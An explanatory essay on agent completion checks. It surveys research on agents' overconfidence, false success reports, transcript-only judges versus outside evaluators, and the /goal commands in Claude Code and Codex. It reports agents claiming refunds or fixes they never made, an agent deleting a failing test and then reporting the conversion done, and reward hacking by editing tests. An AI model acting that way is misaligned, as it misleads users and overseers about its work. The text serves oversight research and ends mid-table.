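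Three further signals measure how much of the question the evidence covers, how far each query differs from the previous one, and whether the agent is still on the subject. After every search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the signals and chooses whether to continue, intervene or stop. Its instructions contain no numeric thresholds, so the model decides what counts as low novelty. If it intervenes, another call to Claude works out why the search is stuck and writes a substantially different query. If it stops the search, the agent has to answer. Code does most of the measuring and the model decides what to do, which reverses the division of labour in Magentic-One.

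The main test used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions.

| Agent | Accuracy without controller | Accuracy with controller | Searches without | Searches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
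| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

With the controller, the agents made 14 fewer searches on average, and their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. AgentCPM-Report made more searches, because it tended to stop too early without the controller. The controller's model calls added about 10% to the running time.

Part of the improvement may come from Claude's help with the queries, since several of the agents run on much smaller models. But ReAct and WebWeaver, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained 3.4 and 3.5 points. The novelty signal seems to matter too. When Soudani and colleagues removed it, WebWeaver's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 43.2% and its searches from 50.7 to 25.6, which suggests that the controller was stopping the agent too soon.

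The controller sometimes made results worse even with the novelty signal. On NeuCLIR, a smaller set of 74 complex topics, it halved the number of searches AgentCPM-Explore made, and the share of relevant documents the agent found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%.

Soudani and colleagues also describe two individual failures. In one, an agent had found the right answer but tried to check which university a film director had attended, which the document collection did not contain. The controller kept suggesting new ways to search for it, so the run took 63 iterations instead of the 32 it had taken without the controller. In the other, the agent had to name a short film. It had found the right document by iteration 13 and ran one more search to check it. That search returned nothing new, so the controller stopped the run, and the agent's final answer did not name the film. Without the controller, the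 agent had given the right title after 37 iterations. A lack of new search results does not show whether the agent has finished the task.

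## How well agents judge their own success

The simplest way to find out whether an agent has finished is to ask it. The refund loop does this when it closes a case based only on the model's answer. A harness can also prompt the model for a number, such as the probability that the refund went through, and compare it with a threshold.

An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be good or bad in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if, for example, tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if successes get higher estimates than failures. In the invented example below, two of five refund cases succeeded.

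| Case | Outcome | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeded | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Succeeded | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Failed | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | Failed | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | Failed | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 40% succeeded | 40% | 72% |

Agent A is calibrated, but its estimates don't show which cases to check. Agent B is overconfident by 32 points, but someone with time to check two cases could choose the two with its lowest estimates, and both would be failures.

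The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The table has 2 × 3 = 6 success-failure pairs. B ranks five of them correctly, which gives 5/6 ≈ 0.83. A ties on all six and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. For calibration, researchers often report the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, measure the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates in its band.

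Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Subtracting 32 points from each of B's estimates would correct their average without changing their ranking. No such adjustment would help A, because its estimates are all the same.

### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to existing software, on average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the one that did the work, estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not run code or tests. Before the work started, it saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards it also saw the finished patch (the proposed change). In one version of this review, it was told to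 look for bugs before giving a number.

The table gives the average estimate in each condition, followed by the AUROC.

| Model and true success rate | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |

All nine averages are well above the true success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, every model was overconfident about other models' patches as well as its own, so favouritism towards its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

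The estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. The difference may be chance. Claude's 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and if there were no real difference, all three models would still favor the earlier estimates about one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a setting, while the reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch that turned out to fail.

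Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The drop did little to distinguish successful runs from failing ones, because confidence fell about as much in both, and Claude's fell slightly further in successful runs. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

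Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tested. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, but each review cost a little over twice as much. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a search. The reviewer looking for bugs found that the program would still leave the field out of its output, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

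For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the reviewer's estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so it did little to separate the two. A simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01 without any extra review. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which would be an improvement in discrimination, but neither difference is statistically significant.

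Polling several models would not have solved the problem either. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Reports of success after a failure

An overconfident estimate does no harm if nobody relies on it. False success, in which an agent reports completing something it has not done, is more serious. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted such cases in two benchmarks.

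The first set of runs came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and covered eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion or admit failure. A person who read 200 of the messages agreed with the resulting labels 91.5% of the time. In AppWorld, where coding agents handle email, payments and shopping in simulated apps, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases.

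| Setting | False successes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 45% | 393 failed runs |
| tau2-bench, retail | 47–48% | 895 failed runs |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% | 442 failed runs |
| AppWorld | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs in which the agent stated an outcome |

Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes come to about 6% of all 9,876 runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often used its long reasoning to explain why an action must have worked instead of checking. False success was rare in telecom, which may be because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it had only 15 cases.

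The AppWorld figure leaves out two agent designs that never wrote "fail", and all runs that ended without a status. The remaining agents reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. These agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Other counts are much lower, partly because they measure different things. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that claiming an action that never happened was the main fault in 2.5% of the 648 model-task combinations that failed all three attempts. Each combination got only one label, so a false claim that followed another mistake may not be counted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of all the real coding sessions it examined, not just the failed ones.

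### Why model judges missed it

A common safeguard is to have another model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five models and five prompts on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The best combination separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judges the official task specification, which the agent had not seen, didn't improve the best score.

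Advani thinks the judges did poorly because they relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "has been successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 more likely to be complete than runs with an admission of failure. Relying on an admission is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed, but treating a confident message as evidence of success is a mistake. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and the other judges stayed below 0.64.

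Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. Such a classifier counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in a run, gives less weight to those that appear in nearly every run, and learns from labelled examples which counts go with false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Like the judges, it doesn't check the database. Its advantage is that it had learned from the known outcomes of similar runs.

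The AppWorld test used only failed runs, and the task was to tell agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A classifier that read only the sequence of calls to the apps reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. This gap is not very informative, because a perfect judge would call every run incomplete and score about 0.5. The classifier's result is real, but the agent's own status already gives the same information. An operator would want to separate true from false reports of success, which only the tau2-bench test measured.

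The classifier may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. It may partly be detecting the phrases Advani used to label the runs, although masking its 30 strongest features hardly changed the result. When it was trained on airline cases and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored no better than 0.70 on average. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the score back to 0.83. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn more generally that much of the reported success of failure detectors comes from simple regularities, such as failing runs being longer.

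The classifier is still useful for choosing which runs to review. Flagging a tenth of the runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were correct. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, a reviewer would read 100 and find 50, leaving 20 among the other 900. Advani says that the best judge caught only 13% when flagging the same share of runs. But the published precision figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's, so even a perfect judge could have caught at most about 22% by flagging a tenth of them. The AUROCs, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

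### Robots and data analysts

Code and customer service may be unusual kinds of work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, as controllers of a simulated household robot. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, from waving a hand to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for instance by making the robot drop an object, and the model had to notice this from the next picture and status report.

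Each of the eight models listed the requirements it expected to meet or believed it had met before starting, in every round and after finishing. It also stated its confidence that the list was exactly right. All eight judged the final outcome more accurately after finishing than before starting. Their confidence was still generally too high, with calibration errors of 9 to 35 percentage points in the final review.

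Judgements of current progress got worse over the same period. Late in a run, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, an error that would keep Magentic-One's stall counter at zero. In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread, and the model concluded from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten the bread, though the bread was visible on the floor. Such mistakes also made forecasts less accurate, by 27 points on average when a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast.

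Discrimination was considerably better than in the coding study, with AUROC ranging from 0.69 to 0.86 in the final review. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ much more in difficulty, so a model can score well by recognising that waving is easier than cleaning. Yang and colleagues also fitted a simple correction to each model's confidence, which reduced the calibration error for every model and type of judgement without changing the order of the estimates. For forecasts made before starting, the error fell from 14–55 points to 7–13 points.

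Data analysis often has no known right answer, so *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent's conclusions were stable. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It answered each question 100 times on the real data, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns, and another 100 times on data whose columns the researchers had shuffled to destroy any relationship. For every dataset, at least one run on the real data supported a "yes", but for six datasets the full set of runs did not.

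A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) between these estimates and the actual share was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates lay between 30 and 70. The agent's main failing was that it couldn't tell a typical result from a fluke, not that it was confidently wrong. This is only indirect evidence about self-assessment, because the question was hard and the agent was judging another agent's work. Still, it suggests that asking an agent how robust its analysis is cannot replace running the analysis again.

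### Newer models and training

Agents' judgement of their own success is improving in some respects. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their probability of success before each of 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 points, compared with 22 and 38 for two small ones. It was also better at picking out successful attempts. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts per task by one of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, and asked it to pick the best. A random pick passed 42.0% of the time, Qwen's pick 54.2% and GLM's 64.6%. At least one of the 32 attempts was successful on 85.0% of the tasks.

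Newer models also make fewer false claims. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than previous models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy quoting another Anthropic system card, the rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. False-success rates for older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones. These results don't show that a model can predict failures it hasn't noticed.

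Telling agents more about the task seems to help them judge their own success more than longer reasoning does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their scores by less when they had more information about the task, while more reasoning had almost no effect.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on household tasks described in text. At every step the model stated its confidence c that the run would succeed, and part of its reward was

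1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honesty. If the true chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 90% earns 0.35.

The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this came from the model learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ability to distinguish successful runs from failed ones improved less. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

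Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. The trained model got better at recognising early on which tasks it would fail, but not measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a second experiment with text adventure games found some improvement in the first few steps. Recognising hard tasks is enough for a harness that decides which tasks to hand to a person, but deciding whether today's refund went through requires information about that particular attempt.

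### What a designer can use it for

The evidence best supports using an agent's estimates of its own success for ranking. A harness can have the model choose among several attempts, as GLM-5.2 did with some success, or send the cases with the lowest estimates to a reviewer first. It should recalibrate the estimates on past runs before comparing them with a threshold. Designers should also check that the estimates predict success better than a simpler measure, such as the number of steps taken so far. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of four models didn't consistently predict outcomes better than that step count.

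It is also reasonable for an agent to ask for help when its confidence is low, since an unnecessary request takes a few minutes of someone's time. But many failures occur when confidence is high, so whoever runs the agent should also review a random sample of high-confidence cases.

Code can safely use an agent's confidence estimate to add a check, but high confidence alone should never be enough to waive one. If an agent can exceed the refund limit whenever it is sure enough, the limit won't stop its overconfident mistakes.

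An agent's own judgment is an unreliable guide to when a run should end. It may say it has finished when it has not, and the coding agents' loss of confidence halfway through was no reason to give up. When an agent proposes to close a refund case, the code can first check the payment system for a refund with the right order number and amount. If no program can check the goal, as with "resolve the complaint fairly", the harness needs a person or a separate evaluator, and the information available to that evaluator matters a great deal.

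## Claude Code's goal command and what a completion judge can see

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Normally it stops when it judges its own work finished, and the user has to type another instruction if it isn't. In May 2026 Anthropic added a command, `/goal`, that gives this decision to a second model. The user types a completion condition, a statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* uses this example:

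```
/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean
```

A lint step runs a program that looks for careless or badly formatted code. Claude starts work at once, with the condition as its instruction. Each time it finishes a turn, which may include many tool calls, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a judge, which is a small, fast model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku series. If the verdict is that the condition isn't met yet, Claude starts another turn.

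### How a run continues and ends

With invented function names, and leaving out retries and background work, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
while True:
    error = run_turn(conversation)              # MODEL works, code runs its tools
    if only_user_can_fix(error): break          # code
    verdict, reason = judge(condition, conversation)  # second MODEL, no tools
    if verdict in ("met", "impossible"): break  # MODEL judges, code obeys
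    if no_tools_for_several_turns(): break      # code
    conversation.append(reason)                 # code
```

The judge gives a short reason with each verdict. After "not yet met", Claude uses the reason to guide its next turn. The harness records "met" as a success and "impossible" as a failure, and ends the run in both cases. Without the "impossible" verdict, an agent with an unreachable goal could keep spending money until someone noticed.

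Code in the harness also clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance or a conversation that is still too long after the harness condenses it. According to Anthropic, recent versions retry up to three times after a temporary failure, such as an overloaded server, and then pause. If Claude answers the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool, the harness returns control to the user. This rule stops an agent that only writes replies, but not one that keeps running the same failing test.

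The harness handles slow work better than OpenHands' stuck detector, which could misclassify waiting as a loop. If a command is still running in the background when a turn ends, the harness skips the completion judgement. After 30 minutes it prompts Claude to read the command's output and stop anything that is stuck. It repeats the prompt an hour later and then every two hours.

A limit on the number of turns is less reliable. Anthropic advises writing it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". Claude then reports its progress against the limit, and the judge decides from the conversation whether Claude has reached it. Unlike the hard cap in the refund loop, this is a soft constraint, because it depends on one model to keep count and another to detect when the limit is reached. A firm limit needs ordinary code to end the process.

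The goal command doesn't change Claude's permissions. In manual mode, Claude still asks before using a tool that the settings don't allow, so an unattended run also needs "auto mode", which approves tool calls automatically. With both on, the user no longer has to approve each action or start each turn, so the permission checks outside the model matter more.

### Good and bad conditions

The judge has no tools, so it can't open a file, run a test or query a database. It is a transcript-only evaluator, which works only from what the agent said and produced. An outside evaluator runs where the agent can't reach it and measures the state of the world directly.

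The condition therefore has to be provable from the conversation. Passing tests works well as a condition because Claude has to run the tests, and the judge can then read their output. This output is better evidence than Claude's own statement that the tests pass, because it comes from the test program. But if Claude edits a file after the last test run, the output applies only to the old version, and the judge has to notice this.

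| Condition | What the judge would need to see |
|---|---|
| "Make login more reliable" | Nothing would settle it |
| "All tests in `test/auth` pass" | The output of the tests |
| "`npm test` exits 0 and no other test file is modified" | The exit code and a list of changed files |
| "The new login page brings in more users" | Visitor figures that may never enter the conversation |

The first condition is too vague for the judge to do much except agree or disagree with Claude's opinion. The third follows Anthropic's advice to name one measurable result, say how Claude should prove it and add any constraint that matters. It includes a constraint because the quickest way to get rid of a failing test is to change or delete it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real session in which an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent deleted one that failed,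 noted this in its reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

The last condition is clear and measurable, but a judge that sees only the transcript can't reliably check it. If Claude writes that the number of users has gone up, the judge can assess only whether the claim is plausible.

### A script in place of the judge

A Stop hook is a check that Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. `/goal` is a Stop hook that uses a model and lasts for one session. A user can also define a Stop hook in a settings file. That hook applies to every session in the file's scope and can run a script.

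For the refund agent, such a script might check a case in which the shop owes $60 on order 4417:

```
def may_stop():
    refund = payments.find(order=4417)    # code: asks the payment system
    return refund is not None and refund.amount == 60
```

The script never reads the conversation, so a confident closing message can't affect its result. If the agent reports a refund that the payment system has no record of, the run continues. A script like this would catch the false successes that Advani's model judges often missed, but only where somebody can write the condition as code. The script also has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it, because a coding agent with write access to its own checks could change them together with the program.

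Anthropic also offers an option in between, where an agent acts as the hook. This second agent can run the tests itself instead of relying on the conversation. It can gather more evidence than the judge behind `/goal`, but its verdict is still a model's judgement and can be wrong in the same ways.

### The same command in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got its own `/goal` slightly earlier, on 30 April 2026 (Vaughan, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal again serves as both the first instruction and the completion criteria. The main difference is that OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* mentions no separate judge. The model that does the work also compares the goal with evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, and marks the goal complete.

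In practice, a model reads the evidence and decides whether Codex is done, though OpenAI writes that "the evidence decides." The instruction to check carefully is a soft constraint. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the prompt that the harness inserts between turns, which instructs the model to break the goal into testable parts, check each part against files or command output, and not mark the goal complete on indirect signs alone.

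Codex's model can open any file it needs, so it is better informed than Claude Code's judge, but it is judging its own work. A separate judge isn't necessarily much stricter, though. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own.

Code controls most of the rest. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or mark its budget as used up. Codex starts a new turn by itself only if the goal is active and within budget, nothing else is running and no user message is waiting. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, code suppresses the next automatic turn. Near the end of the token budget, a second prompt tells the model to summarise its progress instead of starting new work. OpenAI notes that reaching the budget doesn't count as completing the goal.

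| Mechanism | Who decides that the work is done | What the decision can draw on | Limit on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/goal` in Claude Code | A second, smaller model | The conversation | A clause in the condition, which the judge interprets |
| Stop hook with a script | Code | Anything the script can reach | Whatever the script counts |
| `/goal` in Codex | The working model | Files, tests and logs it chooses to inspect | A token budget tracked by the system |

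OpenAI's advice on completion conditions is close to Anthropic's. "Improve performance" is a weak goal. A strong one is to bring p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds wouldn't meet that goal. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report that instead of claiming success.

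In a longer example, Codex had to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on training neural networks to manage financial risk. Nobody could fully check the reproduction because the original random seeds, training data and saved networks weren't available. OpenAI's version of the goal required Codex to attempt every headline result and report separately what it reproduced, what it only approximated and what it could not do. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, trained new networks and reported a partial, approximate reproduction. A reader can check this condition, but only by reading the report and judging whether its labels are right.

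### An experiment that changed only the evaluator

Neither company's guide gives an error rate for its judge. Park and Choi (2026) measured one in a pilot experiment published in July, in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and changed only the evaluator that accepted or rejected the agent's work.

The agent's goal was to get as many sign-ups as possible on a website where people sign up for a service. It could edit the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. Many different changes might help, and no ordinary software test can show which ones will.

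The visitors were simulated. After each change, a program measured four properties of the site: whether the page clearly asked visitors to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. It combined them into a weighted sum s and turned this into a probability of signing up,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

In effect, each simulated visitor had a random number between 0 and 1 and signed up if that number was below p. The numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so the count of sign-ups changed only if the site changed.

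Park and Choi kept the agent from accessing this count by running it and the visitor program in separate containers (isolated environments) on two networks with no route between them. The visitor program could read the site's files, but the agent could reach neither the program nor its records. Before every run, they put a secret string on the visitor program's network and confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch it, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

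In each cycle the agent proposed a change and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. Code published accepted changes, rolled back rejected ones and passed the evaluator's reason to the agent. Whatever the evaluator decided, a separate monitor recorded the effect on sign-ups. Each run had six cycles, and each of the three arms had three runs:

- In the self-report arm, code accepted any change that the agent made and explained.
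- In the judge arm, a stronger model than the agent read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could bloat the page and put visitors off. It couldn't see the sign-ups.
- In the outside arm, code accepted a change only if sign-ups rose, and told the agent the new count and the difference.

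The judge had considerably more information than the `/goal` judge, which reads only the conversation. The `/goal` judge is also usually a smaller model than the agent.

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would raise sign-ups, but in 30 of them (56%) sign-ups stayed the same or fell. The table shows what each evaluator did with the changes. The last two columns are averages over three runs, each starting from about 33 sign-ups.

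| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | Improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 of 18 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside | 8 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One self-report run shows how the losses came about. The agent first removed two steps from the process, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47. Rewriting a passive landing page then raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. With no large improvements left, the agent added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, all commonly recommended for such pages, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the loop had recorded six improvements.

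The strong judge wrongly accepted a new page section with a list of benefits because it looked clean and easy to use, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23. It also wrongly rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they might break links.

Park and Choi then ran a second task in which the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the judge accepted all the changes that met another requirement and no others, so its false acceptances fell from 44% to zero. The self-report arm still accepted everything, and half of those changes achieved nothing.

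An earlier version of the judge got 17% of its acceptances wrong even on the easy task, because the software cut off part of its input and didn't show it exactly what had changed. The errors disappeared once it received the full files, the changes and its past verdicts. The accuracy of a transcript-only judge evidently depends a good deal on how much of the agent's work the harness passes to it.

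### Testing the inference

Park and Choi conclude that an evaluator with access to the world is a "structural requirement" for open-ended goals in the real world, and that a better judge is not enough. The numbers support this less directly than they may seem to.

The design fixed part of the result in two of the three arms. The self-report arm accepts everything by construction, so its 56% is the share of the agent's ideas that didn't work. The agent's claims were useless as a filter because it made the same claim every time. But nobody asked the agent how confident it was, and stated probabilities can carry some information even when they are too high. The outside arm can't accept a harmful change, because it uses the same count that defines harm. Park and Choi acknowledge both constraints.

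That leaves the strong judge, which made 18 decisions. If it had accepted nine changes at random, it would have picked at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time. The result is compatible with a judge that has no skill and with one that is fairly good. Even if the cycles were independent, which they aren't because each builds on the last, four errors in nine acceptances would fit a true error rate anywhere between about 14% and 79%.

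One of the judge's three rejections counted as errors was arguably correct. The agent had removed the email confirmation step, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge objected that this would only bring in unverified users, and a real company might agree. Excluding that case, the judge rejected two of seven improvements. An outside evaluator depends on a good measure, and this one favored a change that its owner might not have wanted.

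The simulated visitors also behave according to a formula whose weights its designers chose. With other weights, such as ones that reward customer praise, some of the accepted changes would have been improvements. Park and Choi reply that their simulation resembles reality in the relevant way, and cite research on online experiments in which roughly two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. That research makes it believable that a judge relying on plausibility would often be wrong, but 44% isn't an estimate for any real website, and Park and Choi don't claim that it is.

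The comparison between the two tasks is the most informative part of the study, because the same judge failed on one and succeeded on the other. But the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in where the evidence is. Checking whether a page has three steps is easier than predicting how visitors will react to it. A useful extra arm would have given the judge the sign-up results after each verdict. If the judge had then learned to predict sign-ups, the problem would have been missing data, which something other than the agent could add to the transcript.

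None of this affects the basic argument that a judge can't verify a fact missing from its input. That argument hardly depends on experimental evidence, and using a stronger judge would only improve the guesses about the missing fact.

An outside evaluator would also make mistakes on a real site, where results are noisy and slow. Suppose 10% of visitors sign up, a change raises this to 11%, and 1,000 people see each version. A rule that accepts a change only if the new version gets more sign-ups would reject this improvement about one time in four, and would accept nearly half of the changes that make no difference. Park and Choi recognise the problem and suggest accepting a change based on a range of likely effects, which would mean waiting for more visitors.

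The rule would also reject necessary maintenance, such as tidying the code, because it leaves sign-ups unchanged. Someone also has to build a separate evaluator for each service, since what counts as success differs. For a short task with a visible result, the judge that `/goal` uses takes less work to set up and is probably sufficient.

### Accept or reject, without the numbers

The outside evaluator blocked harmful changes and also reported to the agent how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. The agent might have done better because it learned from these numbers. To separate the two effects, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the evaluator returned only "accepted" or "rejected".

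| Feedback to the agent | Final sign-ups in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, count and difference | 130, 117, 92 | 113.0 |
| Verdict only | 122, 104, 104 | 110.0 |

The averages were almost the same, and so was the share of useless or harmful proposals, at 56% with the numbers and 50% without. This suggests that most of the benefit came from refusing to publish bad changes. But the runs with full feedback differed by up to 38 sign-ups, so three runs per arm could easily be too few to detect a moderate benefit from including the numbers. In an early version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and final sign-ups didn't clearly differ between the arms, which suggests that an evaluator helps only if the harness acts on its verdict.

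If the result holds, an operator can hide the measurements from the agent without losing much. Hiding them helps in long runs, because an agent that sees exact numbers every cycle could eventually work out the formula and optimise for it instead of for what the operator wants.

### Six weeks of accepted work

Park and Choi got the idea for the experiment from a real website, which they don't name. An agent had run it for about six weeks and 61 cycles, judging each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the situation. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search engine listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation but accepted a description of it as new analysis.

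The operators then replaced the self-assessment with a separate program that checked real results, and in the next few cycles the agent turned from analysis to publishing changes. The case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence about its cause, because it covers a single site without a control and the operators changed both the checker and what they rewarded at the same time. A judge that saw only the transcript, but was told to accept only published changes, might have had much the same effect.

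### When an agent games the condition

Moving the check outside the transcript doesn't help if the agent can pass it without doing the job. This is known as reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made it easy for coding agents to do this. The agent gets a programming problem in a folder that also contains most of the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all of these files. "The tests pass" is true whether the agent solves the problem, writes a program that looks up the expected answers, or changes the tests so that they always pass.

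Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
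|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
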